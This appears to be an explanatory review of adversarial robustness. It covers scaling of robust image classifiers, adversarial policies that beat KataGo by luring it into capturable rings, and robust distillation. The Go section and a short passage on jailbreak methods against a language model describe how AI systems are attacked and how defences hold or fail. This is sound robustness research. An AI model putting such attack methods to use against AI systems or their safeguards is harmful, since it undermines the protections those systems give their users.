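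A difference of 0.9 points is only 90 images in a test set of 10,000, which would be weak evidence on its own. But Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of intermediate size, and robust accuracy was consistently higher for smaller networks trained on more data.

The small network had no teacher, so its result is evidence for data and not for distillation.

### How far the exchange can go

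The same formula gives the extra training compute needed when a network is smaller than the best size for its compute budget. At the best size, the size term and the data term are almost equal. Halving the network raises the size term by 18%, since 2^0.24 is 1.18. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall by about 17%, which takes about 2.3 times as many images because the term shrinks only as D^(−0.23). Training half the parameters on 2.3 times the images takes 15% more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the overhead at about 10%, which corresponds to 2.2 times the images. Either overhead is worthwhile for anyone who will run the network often, because each run takes about half the compute.

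Further reductions quickly become worse value.

| Size relative to the best size | Images needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 1/4 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1/8 | 67 times | 8 times |
| 1/16 | 29,000 times | 1,800 times |
| 1/20 | no number is enough | |

More training data can replace size only up to a point, because extra data can at most reduce the data term to zero. If shrinking a network raises its size term by more than the larger network's entire data term, no training set can make up the difference. If 79 million parameters is the best size with 350 million images, a network with 10 million parameters would need about 23 billion images to match it, and one with fewer than about 4 million could never do so.

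The real limit may come sooner. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs from the fit if a network with under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks did worse there than the formula predicted. The 6-million-parameter network clearly fell short. Including those runs barely changed the constants, but the bottom rows of the table are probably too optimistic. This fits the older finding by Mądry and colleagues that very small networks can fail at adversarial training altogether.

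According to the formula, size and data are about equally valuable near the 79-million-parameter network. Ten times the parameters would add about 2.7 points of robust accuracy, and ten times the images about 2.5. The corresponding figures from Zimmerli and colleagues were 12.5 and 0.5. But experiments that vary size and data separately in adversarially trained networks are much better evidence about attackers who can see the weights.

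### Slow returns and a ceiling

Replacing size with data uses compute more efficiently, but more compute adds little robustness. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with between 36 million and 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps during training, the length of training and whether the training data included an extra 1 million synthetic images. They then fitted a curve to the robust accuracy of the best network at each level of compute.

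Robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise it from 60% to only about 61.4%. Growth rates for ordinary training are much higher. Synthetic images improved the returns considerably. Once they were available, the choice of loss mattered less and network size mattered more, so in this study the extra data made size more useful and did not replace it.

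Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million synthetic images, so their curve might reflect a shortage of data. But Bartoldson and colleagues had hundreds of millions and also saw slow returns. Their best network took about 6.6 times as much compute as their 79-million-parameter one and scored 2.1 points higher.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a result from Gowal and colleagues. They used the same design, loss, training length and number of synthetic images, but got 59.92% where the original paper had 63.58%. They checked their code and settings carefully and couldn't find the cause. The gap is about four times as large as the one between the 79-million and 267-million-parameter networks, so small differences between laboratories should be interpreted cautiously. This is another reason to give more weight to the trend across several networks than to any single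 pair.

The formula also implies a ceiling on robust accuracy. With perfect synthetic images and unlimited model size and data, the loss would still be 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had, the loss could not fall below 0.561, which corresponds to about 84%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images, about 700 million times the compute of their best run.

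To find out where the ceiling comes from, the researchers showed three people and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. The people often failed too, with accuracy 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had correctly labelled all the images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

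Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because a horse now looked like a dog. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the best network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human score to 96.5%.

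The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The ceiling is also an extrapolation to image quality that no generator has reached, so the close agreement at 90% may be a coincidence. The finding about invalid images is more reliable because anyone can check it by looking at the pictures. It means that the test itself causes some of the remaining failures, which would persist for a network of any size. But even on valid images, the best network failed about one time in five, far more often than people did.

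### The record in 2026

The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues still has the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 73.71%. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, more of both than the previous record holder. The 79-million-parameter network is in third place, 2.1 points behind. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the larger network first.

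The second-ranked model is the same large network with an added step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the signals inside the network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most robust. But under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, its score falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

The leaderboard may be incomplete. Bunzel counted 98 adversarially trained networks on it for this task, none newer than 2024. One newer result favours smaller networks. Huang and colleagues trained a "Base"-size transformer, which usually has about 86 million parameters, on 50 million synthetic images. An earlier version of this network had reached 71.31% robust accuracy, better than the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues with the same number of synthetic images and the same length of training. Also training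 the transformer to match the internal features of the diffusion model that had produced the images raised its robust accuracy to 72.03%.

The extra training signal resembles distillation, although the teacher is an image generator and passes on features instead of soft labels. In the experiments, the method also helped without any synthetic images, raising a smaller network from 55.3% to 57.7%, so the generator evidently provides useful information beyond its images. A network of roughly 86 million parameters is now within 1.7 points of the record, using 50 million different synthetic images where the record holder used 300 million.

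On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, a large network also holds the record on RobustBench. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with 50 million synthetic images. The larger, with about 267 million parameters, reached 42.7%, and the smaller, with about 36 million, reached 38.8%. Comparing them at equal data favours the larger network. If both trained for equally long, it used about seven times as much compute, enough to train the smaller one on about seven times as many images.

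## The view that neither size nor data stops an opponent who studies the system

The scaling laws for image classifiers cover attacks of a kind already used in training, which can change each pixel only up to a fixed limit. An opponent with time to study a system can look for a weakness that nobody trained against. Some researchers therefore treat worst-case performance as a separate problem from average performance, one that neither a larger network nor more of the usual data will solve. Their best evidence comes from Go, where programs far stronger than any human lose to an opponent that beginners can beat.

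*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues) argues that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so it has far fewer options than someone writing to a chatbot. And because one player's loss is the other's gain, the game doesn't force a trade-off between playing well and resisting attack.

### Why self-play might leave no weakness

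Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, uses a neural network that mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then tries likely sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 search steps (visits) per move are enough for superhuman play.

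KataGo learned mainly by self-play, which means playing against itself, over about 57 million games. The opponent in these games is always as strong as KataGo, so any mistake that the opponent can punish should cost games, and training should remove it. There is also a theoretical reason for optimism. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Exploitability measures how far a player π falls short of this:

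exploitability(π) = max over opponents ρ of u(ρ, π) − v

Here u(ρ, π) is the opponent's average result against π, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock–paper–scissors, suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who mixes all three evenly breaks even, but one who always chooses paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the player's exploitability is 0.1.

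A program can have a good tournament record and still be highly exploitable. If it beats 999 of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the other one, it has a 99.9% win rate in the tournament but will lose every game to anyone who can copy that one opponent.

Unlike the ideal version, KataGo's training covers only the positions that come up when it plays itself. If neither side ever plays toward a certain kind of position, even millions of games may contain almost no examples of it, and misjudging it doesn't hurt KataGo's results in those games. More games of the same sort, or a larger network trained on them, wouldn't necessarily help.

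### How a small network learned to beat KataGo

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo's strongest well-tested network from 2022 and trained a separate network to beat it. The attacking network started from random weights, played against the frozen copy and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it, as distillation would.

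The attacker also searched differently from KataGo. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent will reply about as well as it would itself, so it avoids plans that depend on a blunder. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which let it find plans that work only because KataGo blunders.

An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full version of KataGo and learn very little. The researchers therefore trained it first against a weak, early version and moved to a stronger one each time the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat the final network playing without search, they increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move.

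Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, since a game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A new attacker trained against the patched version found a much more serious weakness.

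The paper's appendices list the resources on each side. A V100 is an older data-centre chip. The parameter counts are estimates based on the number of operations, since each weight in these networks acts at all 361 points of the board.

| | Attacker | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of layers | 6 | 40 |
| Channels per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Operations per evaluation | 0.7 billion | 33 billion |
| Parameters (estimate) | about 1 million | about 46 million |
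| Training games | 1 million | 57 million |
| Training compute (days on one V100) | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |

The attacker used at most 14% of KataGo's training compute, a share Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10%. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. If the players take each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.95 out of 1, on the scale used for rock–paper–scissors.

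The small network had help in beating the large one. The attacker used 600 visits per move, and about half of them ran the copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies. Even so, the attacker used only about a thirteenth as much computation per move as KataGo did at 4,096 visits. A later attacker of the same size, playing without search, won 13% of its games against a specially hardened KataGo, so the small network by itself must contain part of the winning strategy.

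The attacker is a poor Go player by ordinary standards. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and over more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, it ranked at about the level of a beginner. It predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of its human opponents, which may have cost it some games, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed much. The results are circular, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and human beginners beat the attacker.

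### Groups that loop back on themselves

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing it. In a typical game analysed by a Go expert on the team, the attacker plays so badly at first that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. The attacker then places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A person who had played for a few months might see the danger and save the ring with a simple move, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer be saved.

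For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. In paired test positions that differed by a stone or two, the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. This difference barely affected the score or the best next move, but it greatly changed the evaluation by many versions of KataGo.

Wu suggested that the network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. Rings of this kind are very rare in normal play, so KataGo's training would have done little to correct such a rule. KataGo had been public for years, and enthusiasts and professionals used it heavily, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

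### How much searching helps

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but very slowly.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When KataGo searches with ten million visits per move, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo then uses about 33,000 times as much computation as the attacker, and it still loses most games.

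These win rates don't show whether search helps KataGo judge rings correctly or just makes it less likely to build them. To find out, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. So a feasible amount of search corrects many of these mistakes.

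The attacker in those ten games had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. An attacker trained against more search set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it chose a losing move every time.

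### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether fairly simple changes could protect KataGo. Wu had already begun the most obvious one in December 2022, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. These small shares were enough to reduce the original attacker's win rate to zero.

Attackers that kept training against KataGo's December 2023 network could still beat it. One went from winning 0% of its games to 91% when KataGo searched with 512 visits, still using rings. Another exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. It also won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

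Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the first attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. A retrained attacker then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and more oblong than those of the original attack.

For their second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play, which was meant to preserve its general strength. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions,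 with under 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It won 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits.

Their third defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might be better at recognising a ring that spans much of the board. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play, and it reached roughly top-human level at 32,768 visits. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

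The table gives each attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's. For the nine-round defence, the defender's total includes the compute used for the attackers it trained against.

| Defender | Attacker's share of compute | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
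| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, known positions | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, known positions | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, ninth-round attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds, ninth-round attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

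A program breaks even against an exact copy of itself, so anyone can reach a 50% win rate by using as much training compute as the defender did. The attacks on KataGo are alarming because they used far less. The vision transformer had relatively little training, and the attacker used nearly five times as much compute in total, but the attack shows that the weakness can occur without a convolutional design.

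The nine-round defence made KataGo harder to beat at 4,096 visits. Against undefended KataGo, the original attacker won 94% of its games at that setting after about 1,200 days of V100 training. Against the defended version, the new attacker won only 4% after about 1,400 days, counting the earlier checkpoint it started from. Both defenders had the same network design, so the improvement came from the training games, not from size. A third attacker, which started from the original one, won 91% of its games against the defended version at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

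More search does not make the final version safe. The attacker from the ninth round, which had been through all the earlier rounds and had more compute, won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found it hard to predict when training would produce a breakthrough. The original attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against much more search.

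The hardened version also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the 2022 version of KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. This training method apparently reduced strength in exchange for resistance, though that tradeoff may not be inherent to the game.

Defending against an existing attack takes much less compute than training the attacker. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 days on a V100, while training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might therefore fully protect a Go program. But each round trained KataGo to handle particular rings, and it did not learn what they have in common. To a human player, the variations are all the same trick and call for the same response.

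In Go, training on tens of millions of ordinary games left the weakness in place, while a relatively small number of games against an attacker reduced it considerably. The image classifiers that became more robust with more data also trained on attacked examples. The argument that more data does not stop an attacker is therefore strong for data that contains no attacks but weaker for data that an attacker helped to produce.

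### Whether self-play is to blame

The convolutional design is not the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely explanation. Self-play may give a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, because its only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way.

Results in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) suggest that self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks, on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Both then played the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%. Rings are presumably about as rare in human games as in self-play, so the weakness in both cases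 may come from a lack of examples.

The mixed design is promising and doesn't need a larger network. In similar networks for a smaller board, replacing two of the six convolutional blocks with transformer blocks reduced the parameters from 7.1 million to 6.0 million. But the attacker had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues didn't retrain it against either network. Retraining could make the attacker more effective, as it did against KataGo's own defences, which had also looked excellent at first.

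### How far the evidence reaches

One reason for doubt is that the original attacker transfers poorly to other programs. It won only 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low for an attack, though remarkable for a player at beginner level.

The weakness transfers to other programs much better than the attacker's exact moves do. The team's Go expert learned the attack from the attacker's games and, playing by hand, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server. The expert beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and at least two more programs without needing access to the programs' internals.

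Transfer between versions of KataGo also shows that a fixed attack can be misleading when comparing sizes. The finished attacker did well against a 20-block version but much worse against an early 6-block one, which had the same number of blocks and channels as the attacker. The small version played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones, though it judged the danger no better than the larger version. Earlier in its training, the attacker had beaten this small version easily with other tricks.

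The attacker also had unusual access. It could run KataGo's network on any position as often as it liked, and KataGo didn't change while the attacker trained over about a million games. That is realistic for software that anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and update the model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest such defences but didn't test them. The expert's wins show that limiting access wouldn't help much once an attacker has found a general weakness in a similar open system.

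KataGo's small size is a harder objection to answer. Its 2022 network had roughly 46 million parameters, more than the 10 million Branwen guessed in the exchange with Barak but far fewer than a modern language model has. A later KataGo network, with 60 blocks of 320 channels, was more than twice as large and had five months of training on known ring positions. A retrained attacker still won 47% of its games against it at 4,096 visits. Because the two networks differed in training as well as size, this result doesn't show the effect of size alone. None of these experiments trained Go networks of very different sizes in the same way and then built a new attacker for each.

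The Go results therefore show that superhuman ability doesn't guarantee robustness, but not whether a network thousands of times larger would have the same kind of weakness. KataGo is still useful for its ordinary purposes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to measure the complexity of positions, and its measurements on self-play games stay stable when the search varies from 20 to 200 visits. Staying stable on self-play games is much easier than resisting an opponent who is looking for rings.

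There is some evidence of a similar pattern in language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained in a game against an attacking model, much like the nine rounds in Go. The researchers then ran several established jailbreak methods directly against the trained model. The training reduced the success rate of one method, which repeatedly rewrites a harmful request in readable language, from 45.0% to 7.2%. It reduced the success rate of another, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of text, from 61.6% to 25.3%. Training against an attacker again greatly reduced failures without eliminating them, and the reduction was smaller for the gradient-based attack, which is unlike the readable attacks that the defence mainly targeted.

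## Whether a small network inherits its teacher's resistance to attack

Adversarial training is slow. Distillation might save time, because a laboratory could make one large network robust and then train many small students to copy it. Since 2015, researchers have tested whether students inherit robustness as they do ordinary accuracy, mostly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

### Defensive distillation

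Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation to protect a network rather than to shrink it, so their student had the same design and size as its teacher. They trained the teacher at a high temperature, relabelled the training images with its probabilities, and trained the student on these soft labels at the same temperature. They set the temperature back to 1 when using the student. They expected soft labels to keep the student from fitting the training images too closely, so that a small change to an image would change the student's output less.

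Many attacks use the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the output. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation could shrink these gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. The success rate of one attack, which changes a few pixels to get a chosen wrong answer, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in a single step.

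In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained why the attacks were failing. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the network's raw scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the scores was 5.8 in an ordinary digit network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the scores stay large.

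In the earlier example, a car picture had scores of 6 for "car", 2 for "truck" and −2 for "carrot". After defensive distillation at a temperature of 100, the scores would be about 600, 200 and −200, which gives "truck" a probability of around 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Changing a pixel slightly barely affects a number that small, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, so an attack that relies on the gradient can't tell which way to change the pixels. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the same small alteration still makes the network label the car a truck.

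Attacks that used the raw scores avoided the vanishing gradient, but the one Papernot and colleagues had used gave every change in a score equal weight, even when it hardly affected the final probabilities. Larger scores made this flaw much worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. Their attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images against the distilled network, changing about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and about 45 pixels on a network without distillation. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but distillation clearly hadn't made the network safer.

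*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. Images altered to fool an unprotected network also fooled the distilled one. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later showed that a much simpler gradient method could also get past the defence.

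The teacher in defensive distillation had no adversarial training, so it had no robustness to pass on. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a teacher trained without adversarial examples, which scored 94.75% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under a 20-step gradient attack. Its students, one of the same size and one smaller, also scored 0% under the attack.

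### Copying a robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues then used an adversarially trained teacher with 11.2 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 44.5%. Using only clean images, they distilled it into MobileNetV2, a network of about 2.3 million parameters designed for phones. The student reached a robust accuracy of 38.2%. This kind of distillation took about an eighth as long as adversarial training.

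Students of other teachers inherited much less robustness. A 46-million-parameter teacher with 56.6% robust accuracy produced a student with 21.7%, and another teacher of the same design, with 45.8%, produced a student with 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 28.4% robust accuracy and the student had 1.3%. When the true labels got just 5% of the weight in the loss, the student's robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

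Clean images show the student what the teacher answers at those exact points, but an attacker looks for failures at the points around them. Cropping and flipping the training images helped a great deal, probably because the student then saw the teacher's answers in more places. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) goes further and trains the student on the attacked images themselves. Its loss is

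loss = α · t² · KL(student on x + δ, teacher on x) + (1 − α) · (student's error on x)

KL is the divergence between two sets of probabilities, t is the temperature, and α is the weight on the teacher (in the earlier formula for distillation, it was the weight on the true label). For each batch of images, training works as follows:

1. A ten-step attack finds the permitted alteration δ that makes the student most wrong about the true label.
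2. The teacher labels the original image x, without the alteration.
3. The student's parameters move so that its answer on the attacked image comes closer to the teacher's answer on the original.

In most runs α was 1, so training used the true labels only to generate the attacks. The method took as long as ordinary adversarial training. With the 56.6% teacher, the MobileNetV2 student reached 50.4%, compared with 46.9% for the same network adversarially trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 27.6% and the network trained without a teacher reached 22.8%.

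Defensive distillation had only hidden the gradient, so Goldblum and colleagues used longer attacks to check whether the new method did the same. With 1,000 steps instead of 20, the student's accuracy fell only from 50.4% to 50.0%, and with 100 random restarts it was 50.3%. The network trained without a teacher stayed between 46% and 47% on the same tests.

### Using the teacher's labels throughout

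ARD still uses true labels to guide the attack. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, replaced them everywhere with the soft labels of a robust teacher. In their method, RSLAD, the attack looks for the alteration that moves the student's answer furthest from the teacher's. Training then minimises

loss = (1 − α) · KL(student on x, teacher on x) + α · KL(student on x + δ, teacher on x)

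The temperature stays at 1. The student never sees a true label, so everything it learns about the classes comes from the teacher.

Zi and colleagues tested the changes separately and together on ResNet-18, a design with about 11 million parameters. They trained every version for 300 rounds and tested it with AutoAttack. Standard ARD reached 49.7%. Changing only the attack raised this to 50.35%, changing only the training loss raised it to 49.9%, and changing both raised it to 51.5%.

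The source of the soft labels also mattered. The student reached 51.5% with labels from a robust teacher, but only 42.9% with labels from an ordinary one. That was worse than the 47.9% it reached without a teacher, using a fixed rule that gives the wrong answers some probability. The teacher labels only clean images, so robust training evidently changes its probabilities on those images in a useful way.

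The RSLAD students don't appear to have masked gradients either. If they did, attacks that don't use gradients would succeed more often than attacks that do. But the ResNet-18 student scored 57.9% against an attack that only queries its outputs and 64.1% against images built to fool a different network, both higher than its score under AutoAttack.

### Whether any student beats its teacher

The table compares the robust accuracy of each teacher, its student, and a network with the student's architecture that was adversarially trained without a separate teacher. Where a paper reports two kinds of adversarial training, the last column gives the better result. Goldblum and colleagues used a 20-step gradient attack and Zi and colleagues used the stronger AutoAttack, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

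| Source and images | Parameters, teacher → student | Teacher | Student | Same small network, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46 million → 2.3 million | 56.6% | 50.4% | 46.9% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 11 million → 2.3 million | 44.5% | 50.2% | 46.9% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 11 million → 11 million | 44.5% | 51.2% | 44.5% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 million → 2.3 million | 46.9% | 48.0% | 46.9% |
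| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 46 million → 2.3 million | 28.4% | 27.6% | 22.8% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46 million → 11 million | 53.1% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46 million → 2.3 million | 53.1% | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 267 million → 11 million | 30.0% | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 267 million → 2.3 million | 30.0% | 26.1% | 24.7% |

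Only one student in the table beat a larger teacher, and that teacher was weak. It scored 44.5%, less than the 2.3-million-parameter student design achieved with adversarial training alone. Zi and colleagues later trained the teacher's design with ordinary adversarial training and got about 51%. They seem to have used the same attack, since the 46-million-parameter teacher scores 56.61% in both papers. The other two students that beat their teachers were the same size as their teachers. Every student of a strong, larger teacher was less robust than its teacher, but beat the small network trained without a teacher by 1.4 to 4.8 points.

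Even that advantage depends on how well the comparison network was trained. Both papers report 56.61% accuracy for the teacher under the same attack. Zi and colleagues trained a 2.3-million-parameter network without a teacher and got 51.7% under that attack, which is better than the distilled student of Goldblum and colleagues. When Zi and colleagues reran ARD on this network, it beat ordinary adversarial training by only 1.1 points under the same attack and 2.0 points under AutoAttack.

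A student can resist attacks better than a teacher of its own size, apparently because adversarial training with true labels doesn't make a network as robust as it could be. Zi and colleagues found that training the same design a second time, with the first network as teacher, recovers some of the missing robustness. This gain doesn't come from a larger network's abilities, so it makes the benefit of a large teacher harder to measure.

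In *CAT*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) trained two ResNet-18 networks side by side with different forms of adversarial training, and each also learned from the other's outputs. The two reached 51.0% and 50.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for the best network trained alone. Zi and colleagues had reached 51.5% with a teacher four times the student's size. The laboratories and training lengths differed, but the large teacher seems to have raised accuracy by perhaps half a point more than a partner of equal size did.

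Training with more data has worked better than either. These students all learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A network of about 11 million parameters, trained with 100 million synthetic images and no teacher, reached 58.5% accuracy under attack.

### Why a more robust teacher can be worse

The most robust teacher does not always produce the most robust student. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose and then fell as the teachers got larger, peaking with the 46-million-parameter teacher. The researchers suggested that the larger teachers were too complex for the student to learn from.

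*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. For each of four network designs, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each. They then looked for training images that all 60 networks got wrong under attack, even at each network's most robust point in training.

| Network design | Parameters | Training images, out of 50,000, that no network learned |
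|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 1,697 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 1,559 |

Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable. The network designs differ in more than size, but the pattern supports the view that some resistance requires a large network. The number of unlearnable images also depends on the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, it falls from 5,217 to 38 when the limit on each pixel's change drops from 8/255 to 2/255.

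A large teacher may handle many of these images well and label them with near certainty. The small student can't detect what the teacher relies on, but training still pushes it to be just as certain. Lee and Chung argue that it does so by memorising accidental details of each image, and that an attacker can exploit those details.

### The proof

They prove that this happens for a two-layer student trained by gradient descent on a simplified problem with two classes. Each input consists of several patches, one of which carries a signal that identifies the class, while the rest contain random noise. Most inputs carry a signal that the student can learn. A few carry another kind, and the proof fixes the student's weights so that it can't respond to that kind.

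Two teachers are equally good on the common signal. Like the student, the "good" teacher can't detect the rare signal, so it gives each class a probability of 50% on inputs with that signal. The "bad" teacher detects it and is nearly certain of the right answer. It is called "bad" only because it teaches this student worse, and may well be the better network by itself.

For one training example, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's output is

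slope = (student's probability for the correct class) − (teacher's probability for it)

The student can't detect the rare signal, so it starts near 50% on those inputs. With the good teacher, the slope is about 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so training barely changes the student's predictions there. The bad teacher gives a slope of about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which keeps pushing the student towards certainty. Because the student can use only the noise in those inputs, it memorises the noise.

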